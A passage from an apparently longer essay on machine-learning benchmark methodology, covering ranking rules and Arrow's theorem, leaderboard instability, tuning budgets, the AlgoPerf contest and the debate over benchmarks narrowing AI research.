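Mean rank breaks the last condition, as the example shows. To meet it, a rule must settle each pair separately, and the obvious way is by majority: whichever model wins more tasks ranks higher. This would put A above B in the example, with or without C and D. But suppose three other models, P, Q and R, finish in these orders:

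| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | P | Q | R |
| Task 2 | Q | R | P |
| Task 3 | R | P | Q |

Suppose methods P, Q and R are compared on three tasks. P beats Q on two tasks, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. These majority results form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that any rule that always turns per-task rankings into an overall ranking must give up some other condition, for example by letting one task decide everything.

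Arrow's theorem doesn't cover ranking by mean score, because the mean also depends on the size of each lead. But to use the mean, the organiser must decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another.

Some ranking rules still work better than others in practice. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which tried out voting rules on benchmarks, notes that some rules break the last condition more often than others. Pavão recommends mean rank, despite its flaw, because it gave fairly stable rankings in experiments on machine-learning benchmarks. An organiser can also reduce the problem by fixing the list of methods to compare before computing any ranks.

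### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily changes that should not matter can reorder the rankings on real benchmarks. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use the share of pairwise wins.

For the benchmarks based on wins, they ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched the weaker four-fifths for the set of models that would change this ranking most if added. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks, adding these models moved at least one top model by half the length of the ranking or more.

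Adding models can't change an average, so for the other seven they replaced some of the correct labels with random ones. Randomizing half of a task's labels roughly halves every lead on that task but keeps the models in the same order there. In the example above, doing this to task 3 would cut B's lead there to 5 points and put A first overall. They searched for the amount of noise on each task that would reorder the models most overall.

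They also measured diversity, which is how much the order of the models varies between tasks. It is 0 if every task gives the same order and about 1 if the orders are random.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs that swapped | Largest move by one model, as a share of the ranking's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE (nine language tasks) | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
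| OpenLLM (six varied tests of language models) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The more diverse benchmarks were generally less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that swapped places was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those based on wins. An organiser can easily get a stable ranking by using tasks that all measure nearly the same thing, but then the extra tasks add little information.

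These are worst cases, because the search could randomise 99% or more of a task's labels. A real organiser would never do that, but giving a task very little weight has the same effect on an average score. OpenLLM was unstable even under a milder test that left at least half of every task's labels intact, with 13% of pairs swapped and one model moving by 45% of the ranking's length.

### The benchmark lottery

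The choice of tasks matters even more than their weights. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recomputed the rankings of well-known benchmarks using only some of their tasks. SuperGLUE has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to pick four of them. Of about 55 models, six came first under at least one of the 70 choices, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three.

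They did the same for Long Range Arena, which tests models on very long inputs. The overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they listed. When they left out one task at a time, three different models won across the four combinations they reported. On VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, they ranked 32 models by one task at a time. These rankings' agreement with the overall ranking averaged about 0.6, where 1 means identical, and was negative for some tasks.

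Dehghani and colleagues conclude that a method may look better because it suits the tasks researchers happened to adopt. Their experiments support this, but probably overstate how much the ranking really depends on the task. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of the same design, so their scores may have been close enough for chance to reorder them. Separating real differences between tasks from chance would require a paired test on each task.

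Testing an AI agent can be expensive, so organisers sometimes use fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that random subsets of tasks usually gave rankings close to the full one, but in the worst case, on a science programming benchmark, the correlation with the full ranking was −0.19. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty was safer. The lowest correlation with that method was 0.56, on the same benchmark, which had few such tasks.

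### Better ways to report results

A referee can publish a range of plausible ranks for each entry next to its score. Each of the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified placed between first and sixth in 80% of the resampled rankings. Calculating these ranges takes little computation because nobody has to run the models again. However, the ranges reflect only the luck of which items are in the test, and leave out how much a model's performance varies from one run to the next.

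Tiers group entries that the test can't separate. Using 80% ranges, Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified in the top tier. A more cautious referee could use 95% ranges, which would expand the tier to 24.

Tiers can also be misleading. Suppose the test can't separate A from B or B from C, but A is clearly better than C. Putting all three in one tier hides a real difference, while splitting them into tiers separates two entries that may be equal. *What Comes Next?* avoids tiers for this reason. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring all entries in a tier to share at least one plausible rank, but entries in the same tier can still differ in ability.

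When there are several tasks, the referee can publish each entrant's score on every task and let readers decide how to weight them. This would have helped in a 2025 contest on brain scans. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) reports that in one division a different team won each of the three tasks, and no team was in the top tier on all three. A hospital interested in one task could ignore the overall ranking. Separate scores are less useful to a funder with one prize to award.

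An organiser can also choose to rank one method above another only if it does better on every task. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) takes a related approach. In the four-method example, B beats C and C beats D on every task, so those three have a clear order. A can't be placed, because it wins two of the three tasks but loses to each of the others on task 3.

For contests that need a winner, Pavão suggests a final in which only the best entries from an earlier round compete on fresh data. With fewer finalists, luck affects the result less. If ten models with a true accuracy of 90% compete on 1,000 new images, the winning score will average about 91.5%, compared with 92.9% for a thousand such models. However, a small final may exclude the best method because it was unlucky in the first round, and using separate data for each round leaves fewer items for both. Pavão therefore prefers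 to admit everyone who beats the organiser's baseline. Even then, the winner's score in the final is slightly too high, and an unbiased estimate requires another test on data not used to choose the winner.

When data is scarce, a referee can repeatedly split it into training and test parts, retrain each method on each split and average the results. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) found that using 20 splits instead of one could be equivalent to having up to 11 times as much test data. The referee needs code that can train each method from scratch and enough computing power to run it 20 times. All the data must stay hidden, since otherwise competitors would know some of the test answers.

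## Giving every method equal conditions

A team can win by a margin far too large to be luck and still not have the better method. Suppose teams A and B train on the same images, and A scores much higher on the same hidden test set. Team A tried 1,000 combinations of settings, and team B tried ten. A may also have had faster computers, better software, or a network already trained on other images. The scores are accurate, but they don't show how much of A's lead came from its method and how much from its resources.

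### How the tuning budget can decide the winner

Most methods have settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. To tune a method, a researcher tries different settings, scores each on data kept apart from the training and test sets, and keeps the best. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the computing time, spent on tuning.

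If the scores from random settings follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $k$ trials will average

$$\mu + c_k\,\sigma,$$

where $c_k$ is about 1.2 for five trials, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for 100. The same formula gave the advantage of testing many identical chatbots on LMArena, but that gain was pure luck. Much of the gain from tuning is real, because some settings do produce better models. The mistake is to credit all of it to the method.

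Suppose method A scores 80 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and method B scores 78 with a standard deviation of 3.

| Trials for each method | A's best score, on average | B's best score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| 5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 85.5 |

An author who gives method B 100 trials and method A only five can report a lead of more than four points for B. Equal budgets remove this unfair advantage, but which method wins still depends on the budget, with A ahead at one or two trials and B ahead at five or more. A fair report therefore has to state the budget and ideally give results for several.

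In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), which learn to make images by training one network to fool another. They tried 100 random settings for each kind on four image datasets, then retrained the best version of each 50 times. A "bad" GAN could beat a "good" one if more computation went into tuning it. They found no evidence that any of the GANs consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper.

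Their scores differ more than this conclusion suggests. The metric measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. On photographs of faces, the original GAN averaged 55.0 and the best newer version 30.0. Another newer version, WGAN, had a lower average than the original on all four datasets, although the difference on handwritten digits was only 0.1. Equal tuning made the GANs look much more alike, but some real differences probably remained.

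### Older methods that caught up

In several fields, old methods performed about as well as new ones once researchers tuned both equally well. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two designs from 2016 at predicting the next word of a text. The researchers used the same automatic tuner on all three and gave each the same limit on model size.

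Their metric was perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. These are the results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

| Design | Best earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
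| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS, a design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. The recurrent highway network improved much less, probably because its inventors had tuned it heavily while developing it. Retraining with different random starts changed perplexity by about 0.4. Melis and colleagues treated a difference of 1.0 as reliable, and the LSTM led NAS by 1.4.

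Tuning on the dataset used for testing mattered as much as the design. Earlier researchers had usually tuned their settings on the Penn Treebank and reused them on Wikitext-2, which is about twice the size. An LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with the reused settings and 65.9 with settings chosen for Wikitext-2. That improvement is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs.

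On a third, larger dataset, none of the retuned models matched the best published result. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that they had trained their models for only about a tenth as long as the record-holding model. A comparison therefore has to equalise the computing power used for training as well as for tuning.

There was a similar surprise in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar pictures close together so that a user can search for photographs of, say, the same species of bird. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 14 methods with the same network, giving each 50 rounds of automatic tuning and ten final training runs. It measured how often the picture closest to a given one was of the same kind.

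The contrastive loss scored 68.1% on birds, the highest of the 14 methods. The best newer methods beat it by about four points on cars and three on products from an online shop. Scores had improved somewhat since 2006, but had not come close to doubling.

Musgrave and colleagues traced part of the exaggeration to a poor implementation of the old method in a 2016 paper. It used only half as many pairs of pictures as there were pictures in each batch, so with a batch of 32 it would have learned from 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Later authors kept citing the low score instead of running the old method properly.

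Some papers had also given their own method a better network to start from. One influential 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while its rivals had used the older GoogleNet. With only their earlier training on ImageNet's photographs, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on the bird pictures and GoogleNet 41.1%, so the new method started more than seven points ahead.

Weak comparisons of this kind are common. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 papers on how researchers evaluate machine learning and found unequal tuning and poor baselines in many fields. In document search, for example, a non-neural method from 2004 beat every neural method developed up to 2019. The review doesn't show what share of all papers have these faults, since many of the 107 were written to look for them.

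The problem has continued with large language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules for changing a model's parameters at each training step. Inventors of new optimizers had often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

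Claims about speed also require comparing the methods at either equal accuracy or equal running time. McGreivy and Hakim applied this condition in their survey of fluid equations.

### Random starts

A lucky random start can make a method look better than it is. When Kutz and colleagues trained one network 1,000 times, its test error ranged from about 29 to 185.

A hidden test set stops authors from choosing the run that scores best on the test data. They can still choose the best of many runs on their own validation data, and a team with more computers can do more runs. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) gave several text-generating models 100 trials each and found that the best results usually came from a lucky random start. The paper therefore retrained each model seven times with its best settings and reported the average and the spread.

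Averages from a few runs can be too uncertain to rank methods. Wyder and colleagues trained every method in ctf4science five times. On one long-term forecast of the Lorenz system, reservoir computing's average score was −33, with a standard deviation of 70 points between runs. Over all twelve Lorenz tasks, DeepONet placed second, 2.9 points ahead of reservoir computing. If the variation on each task is independent, the standard error of that difference is about four points, so repeating the five runs with different random starts could easily have reversed the order.

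### The same method in different software

Two programs that supposedly run the same method can give very different results. Liao and colleagues describe a comparison of three programs for TRPO, a method that learns by trial and error. When controlling a simulated running animal, the best program earned a reward of nearly 2,000 and the next best about 500. The difference came from small details of the code that papers often leave out.

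Such details can also make a new method look more important than it is. PPO, the successor to TRPO, came with several extra refinements, such as a better way of setting the network's starting values. PPO without these refinements did worse than TRPO with them. PPO still did better when both had the refinements or neither did, but adding them improved results more than switching from TRPO to PPO did.

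Even the scoring software can affect results. Scores on BLEU, a common metric for machine translation, can change by up to 1.8 points depending on how a program splits and cleans the text. Liao and colleagues point out that only 0.14 points separated first and second place on one translation leaderboard. A common task framework solves this problem because one referee scores everyone with the same program, but it doesn't equalise the software that competitors use to train their models.

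### Eight hours for every method

Wyder and colleagues gave every method they tuned up to eight hours of tuning for each dataset and training task, on a computer with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The software tried random settings, stopped unpromising trials early and judged the rest on training data it had set aside. It then used the best settings to retrain the method on all the training data.

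Equal time can mean very unequal numbers of trials. On the first Lorenz task, training and testing took two seconds for reservoir computing and 15,667 seconds, more than four hours, for ODE-LSTM. Eight hours are enough for over 14,000 complete runs of reservoir computing but fewer than two of ODE-LSTM. The actual difference was probably smaller, because the software stopped bad trials early and could also limit the number of trials. Still, ODE-LSTM may have placed fifth on Lorenz partly because the search could cover so little of its range of settings.

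Counting trials instead would favour slow methods, because each of their trials uses far more computing power. The better rule depends on what is scarce. An engineer with one computer and a deadline should prefer equal hours, while a researcher who wants to know how good a design can get should give each method enough trials for its score to stop improving.

Wyder and colleagues also tested six forecasting models that were pretrained on other data, without any further training or tuning. The best of them on Lorenz, Sundial, averaged 45.3, which would have placed it fifth among the tuned methods. Because Sundial benefited from outside data and the other methods from tuning, their scores don't show which design learns better. Wyder and colleagues sensibly list the pretrained models in a separate table.

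### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, goes much further in equalising conditions. Entrants may change the method for updating the model, the order of the training data and the number of examples processed at once. The organisers fix everything else, including the network, the data and the computers. They measure how long each algorithm takes to reach a set level of performance on several tasks, called workloads.

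The first contest had eight workloads, including speech recognition, translation and reconstructing medical scans. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that ten teams sent in 18 algorithms. Teams could choose between two sets of rules for tuning:

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What a team submits | An algorithm and a range of settings to try | An algorithm that needs no outside tuning |
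| Trials on each workload | Five, and only the fastest counts | One, and any tuning during it counts as training time |
| Time limit | Standard | Three times as long |
| Winner | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
| Winner's average gain in speed over the baseline | About 28% | About 8% |

Under both sets of rules, a team had to use the same settings, or the same range of settings, for every workload. The organisers repeated the whole process five times with different random starts and took the median time. On one image workload, the baseline and two entries reached the target at least once but failed in most of the repetitions, so they got no credit for their successful runs.

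The organisers also prepared variants of six workloads, for example by changing part of the network. If an algorithm couldn't train the variant fast enough, it lost its score on the original workload. The variants served a similar purpose to a hidden test set, because they penalised algorithms that worked only on the exact workloads entrants had practised on.

An algorithm's score depends on its time relative to the fastest entry. If it takes $r_w$ times as long as the fastest on workload $w$, and there are $W$ workloads, its score works out to

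$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\max\left(0,\ \frac{4-r_w}{3}\right).$$

The fastest entry on a workload gets 1 point, an entry that takes twice as long gets 0.67, and one that takes four times as long or misses the target gets 0. An algorithm that takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest on all eight workloads averages 0.83, while one that is fastest on four and fails on the rest averages 0.5. Distributed Shampoo could therefore win even though it was fastest on only two workloads.

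The 28% figure is less certain than it looks. When an algorithm missed a target, the calculation assumed that the algorithm would have reached it just after the time limit, which favors algorithms that fail often. One entry ranked third by average speed although it had a valid time on only four of the eight workloads.

Comparing results under the two sets of rules also gives an estimate of how much tuning helps. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculated that the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW would have ranked eighth under the external rules. Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster than this version on the seven workloads that both could train. Because the algorithms differ, the extra trials may explain only part of the gap.

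Scoring the entries under equal conditions took about 49,000 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, or more than five years of continuous use. Few researchers proposing a new method could run this much computation for their own paper.

### The 2026 results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on a new version with newer computers and a ninth workload, training a language model. It tested 13 entries under the self-tuning rules, each using one configuration for all nine workloads. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, though it reached the target on only six of the nine. The second-placed entry was officially a newer algorithm, but its settings made it practically equivalent to AdamW, so a well-tuned version of the standard method beat several algorithms intended to replace it.

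The choice of target affected the ranking. Muon, a newer algorithm that had looked promising for language models, came sixth. It often narrowly missed the targets, but rose to first when the organisers made every target 12% easier. An engineer who can accept slightly worse performance might reasonably choose Muon over the official winner.

The choice of software framework affected results even in this tightly controlled contest. Entrants could use either PyTorch or JAX, two popular programming frameworks. The PyTorch version of Schedule-Free AdamW won, but the equivalent JAX version finished outside the top three and reached the target on a different set of workloads. Kasimbeg and colleagues think this is because the workloads run at different speeds in the two frameworks.

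### Closed and open rules

AlgoPerf has closed rules, meaning the organisers fix everything except the part they want to compare. Under open rules, each team may use any method to get the best score. Researchers who want to know whether a new optimizer is better than AdamW need closed rules, because otherwise they can't tell what caused a difference in scores. Open rules suit a funder or customer who wants the best available result, whatever method produces it.

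In the more open "modded-nanogpt" challenge, entrants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible and may change the network and the optimizer together. The records show how fast people have trained such a model. But if a new record uses both a new network and a new optimizer, the time alone doesn't show which one helped, or whether the optimizer would help with a different network.

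Closed rules can be unfair in a less obvious way, because the fixed conditions may suit some methods better than others. In the first AlgoPerf contest, the required software prevented Schedule-Free AdamW from handling one common kind of network layer as its inventors had intended. The organisers fixed this in the new version. Lucic and colleagues gave nearly all their GANs the same network, although none had been designed for it. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their setup might have favoured the LSTM.

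The same choice arises when testing current AI systems. A language model needs software that shows it the task, passes on its actions and may help it keep track of what it has tried. Suppose a model scores 95% on a reasoning test with software adapted to it, but 70% with the standard software. The model is the same both times, so the 25-point difference comes from the software.

If model B, from another company, scores 80% on the standard setup, B leads under closed rules. A's 95% shows what it can do with suitable software, which matters to a customer who can use the same software. The two scores don't show that A is the better model, because B didn't have a setup adapted to it. A fair comparison under open rules would let B's developer adapt the setup too, with the same limits on time and computing power.

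## How the framework favours some methods and research habits

A contest with equal conditions still rewards only what its metric measures. If the metric is accuracy, a method gets no credit for being cheap to run, easy to understand or likely to improve later. That may suit the organiser of a single contest. But conferences also use scores to decide which papers to accept, and funders use them to choose projects. Researchers therefore have good reason to work on whatever will raise a score soonest, which can change what a whole field studies over many years.

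Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks rescued AI in the late 1980s and prepared the way for deep learning, but then left little room for other approaches. They borrow the word "monoculture" from farming, where planting a single crop can produce large harvests but reduce variety.

### What an accuracy table leaves out

Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of how accuracy grows with the number of training examples. Koch and Peterson report that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these plots. An invented example shows what readers lose:

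| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 93% |

A contest that supplies a million examples would publish only the last row. B would win easily, and few people would work on A, although A is much better for diagnosing a disease with 100 known cases.

Leaderboards can also omit the cost of a result. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. On a leaderboard that lists only scores, a cheaper method that scored nearly as high would get no credit for its lower cost.

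Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a method explains what it predicts. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape very well, which is what CASP scored it on, but Koch and Peterson point out that biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds into that shape.

Mathematical theory has lost influence too. In the 1980s and 1990s, theorists looked for methods that could provably learn from limited data and computing time, or that kept models simple. Large neural networks fit these theories badly, because their training is not guaranteed to find the best solution and bigger networks often predict better. In 2017, while accepting a prize for earlier work, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that rejecting a method because nobody can yet explain its success is like searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped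 them elsewhere.

LeCun's reply is convincing for someone who needs a method today. It is a weaker guide to what researchers should study, because a method can't improve if nobody works on it.

Benchmarks can narrow the choice of problems as well as methods. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argued that the UCI collection of datasets had drawn too much effort into classification (predicting categories) and regression (predicting numbers), and away from other kinds of learning.

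### From many methods to one

Koch and Peterson base their history on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI publication venues. One turning point in that history was the first contest in Wayne's speech programme, in 1987. It compared Carnegie Mellon's system of hand-written rules with the company BBN's hidden Markov model, which used statistics to work out the most likely words. BBN's model won narrowly, although linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The next year, with five more teams competing, it won clearly.

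For the next 25 years, decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models, neural networks and other families of methods competed on benchmarks. Computers were slow and datasets were small, so each family had a reasonable chance of winning. Reviewers still cared about theory and efficiency.

This changed after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to LeCun's network of 1989, but with 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Graphics processors made training at this scale practical. Researchers learned that they could reliably raise scores by enlarging networks and datasets. The safest way to publish was to make a small improvement to the best existing network.

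Large technology companies had the most data and computers, so they gained influence. In 2022 the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Kenneth Church, who used to direct language research at Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters."

To check this history, they searched the papers for keywords belonging to five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat until the data ended in 2018. Because the field was growing quickly, the other approaches' share of papers shrank. But they had not died out, and Koch and Peterson exaggerate when they say that these methods "effectively faded away".

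Benchmarks can't have produced the monoculture by themselves, because they had been in use for 25 years without producing one. Koch and Peterson accept this and give large roles to computing power, data and corporate money. They can't separate the effect of benchmarks from these other causes, because they have no comparison field with the same computers and money but no benchmarks.

A larger study found that the narrowing began later. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers' main keywords were distributed. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design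 behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Both studies can be right, because deep learning could have taken over AI conferences before it affected computer science as a whole.

Lu and colleagues also counted about 919,000 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 54% ended in AI. The other 46% ended in systems or theory, so researchers moved into AI more often than out of it. They did not test whether benchmarks caused either trend.

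Other sciences show a similar shift. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that since 2015 the use of deep learning has grown faster than scientific output overall in all four broad areas it studied. The use of linear and logistic regression, which researchers often use to estimate how much each factor matters, has stagnated or grown more slowly than output.

### New methods that start out worse

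Bourlard (1995) warned in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* that pursuing only what reduces errors often suppresses innovation. Researchers had tuned the leading methods for years, so almost any truly new approach would make more errors at first. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a longer version of the paper in a journal.

For example, suppose an established recogniser has an error rate of 20% and improves by half a point a year. A new one starts at 26% but improves by two points a year. The new method will catch up after four years, but it will look worse at the first three annual reviews. A funder who looks only at the latest scores will cancel it. Looking at the rate of improvement would help, but early progress on a new method is often easy and may not last.

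In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues later described a recogniser for news broadcasts that combined a hidden Markov model with a neural network. Neural networks eventually became the dominant method in speech recognition, so Morgan had backed the right kind of method. They also outperformed other methods on the usual metric, the word error rate, so the pressure for low errors had at most delayed them. It is much harder to know how many other good ideas this pressure stopped, because researchers rarely publish scores for methods they have abandoned.

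### Too few datasets, or too many

Researchers tend to test their methods on the same few datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it studied, more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same dataset, KITTI. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), the top 5% of computer-vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined.

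The people who build benchmarks are also concentrated in a few countries. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, attribute 83% of the language-model benchmarks they studied to the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The true share may be lower, because their registry favours well-documented projects in English.

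Their figures for institutions are less reliable. They estimate that the leading institution holds 31% of all influence, based on citations and on how many programmers have bookmarked its benchmarks. They report a concentration index, the sum of the squares of every institution's share, of 0.042. A 31% share alone would add $0.31^2$, about 0.096, to that sum, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

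Concentration on a few datasets is weak evidence of bias. Researchers need to test their methods on the same data to compare them, and they can test many different methods on one dataset. Concentration can also rise because fewer new datasets appear. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for computing modelled on nerve cells, found that citations were more concentrated in 2025 than ever before, and suggests that this may be the reason.

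Using too many datasets causes the opposite problem. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) looked at 1,046 evaluations of pretrained models for satellite images and similar data, and argues that nobody can tell which model is best. The evaluations were spread over about 400 benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of the evaluations. The number of benchmarks that appeared in just one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

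Companies can also choose flattering tests for their language models because they don't all report the same benchmarks. Common task frameworks were supposed to remove this freedom. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in only one release.

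Researchers keep creating new benchmarks partly because they can publish papers about them. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that benchmark papers rose from 10% of all papers in 2022 to 18% in 2025 at the AI conferences it covered.

### The case for open competition

AI research before benchmarks fell short of the ideal that critics sometimes compare benchmarks with, in which experts weigh every merit of a new idea. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recalled small demonstrations that people judged by how amazing they seemed. Funding came as "patient money", with no required results, and went mainly to a few American institutions. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher of the time, said that students of a handful of famous professors were "in" and everyone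 else was out.

Open scoring let researchers show that unpopular methods worked. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that before 2012 many researchers considered deep networks impractical and inelegant. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept it. Hidden Markov models benefited in the same way in 1987. A system that rewarded elegance and theory would probably have held both methods back.

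Donoho gives a broader defence. He attributes AI's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", which lets a researcher rerun someone else's experiment within minutes and then try to improve it. It has three ingredients, and he describes what happens when one is missing:

| Missing ingredient | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Clinical research on private patient records | Others can't test their methods on the same cases |
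| Shared code | The Netflix Prize | Others can't build directly on the winning program |
| A challenge with a metric | Open-ended analysis of a public dataset | Researchers have no common goal to improve on |

When a field has all three, researchers quickly copy each improvement on the leaderboard and look for the next one. Donoho warns that contests alone don't reliably produce lasting knowledge, because a winning entry may be a set of random adjustments that happened to do well. Other researchers have to examine the code to find out what mattered.

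This is a plausible account of why scores improve so quickly, but Donoho supports it mainly with examples of successful fields. Those fields also had far more computing power than before, and his examples can't show how much progress the fields would have made without shared code and challenges.

Hardt and Recht likewise put benchmarks at the centre of deep learning's recent progress. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because statisticians would have locked the test data away instead of letting everyone reuse it. It accepts that benchmarks serve the aims of industry and give large companies an advantage, but says the success of benchmarks is undeniable. The speech tests had also brought back government funding, and without it there would have been much less research of any kind.

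### Would deep learning have won anyway?

Donoho doubts that deep learning was essential. He argues that other methods would also have improved greatly if companies had spent billions on them. He adds that a more explainable design, which needs much less computing power, could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012. If someone had entered that design in the competition, companies might have invested in it instead.

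Donoho means this as praise for the framework, but it also supports the critics. If he is right, the result of one contest helped direct a decade of investment towards a method that may not have been the best available. But his argument relies on hindsight, because nobody entered the alternative, and a famous result is much easier to match once someone has shown that it is possible.

Deep learning later won in speech recognition, translation and protein structure prediction, where the organisers, data and metrics were all different. An oddity of ImageNet can't explain these wins, so deep learning's advantage in accuracy must be largely real.

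Contests don't always favour neural networks. Simple statistical methods did well in the early forecasting competitions, and small decision trees won M5 in 2020, eight years after AlexNet. Koch and Peterson report that machine learning could not overcome the shortage of data in a 2017 contest on predicting the lives of children in fragile families. A contest scored by accuracy favours whatever method predicts best from the data supplied, and a large neural network is likely to win when organisers supply millions of examples.

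AlexNet might well have lost under other metrics. A decision tree is much easier to explain, and a contest with only a few images per category would have removed AlexNet's main advantage. Deep learning's lead in accuracy was real, but that doesn't mean it deserved nearly all of the field's attention. A fair test would require spending similar sums on a rival method. Companies have little reason to do this, because a larger network brings a fairly predictable improvement. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance".

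### Rewarding other merits

The most direct remedy is to score something besides accuracy. Donoho gives the example of Benchopt, which compares optimisation algorithms by running time as well as by the accuracy of their solutions. The AlgoPerf contest similarly ranked training algorithms by speed. Such contests can identify efficient methods that might not stand out in a table of final accuracy, but this does not mean that they lead more researchers to work on efficiency.

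Organisers can also publish several scores without naming an overall winner. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes two examples. The HELM project tests each language model on many tasks with many metrics, and the websites of Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI track cost and speed alongside ability.

Such profiles can reveal strengths and weaknesses that an average hides, as they did in ctf4science, but companies can still choose what to advertise. HELM's creators wanted to stop developers from choosing their own tests, but three years after its release in 2022, the developers that Baack and colleagues studied were still choosing their own.

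Another proposal is to create more benchmarks, so that no single one controls the field. Cebrian and colleagues simulated this. At each step, a researcher either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{A_i^{1.5}\,e^{-\beta O_i}}{\sum_j A_j^{1.5}\,e^{-\beta O_j}}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the popularity of benchmark $i$, $O_i$ is how much researchers have overused it recently, and $\beta$ is how strongly they avoid overused benchmarks. If two benchmarks are equally overused and one is four times as popular, researchers are eight times as likely to pick the more popular one.

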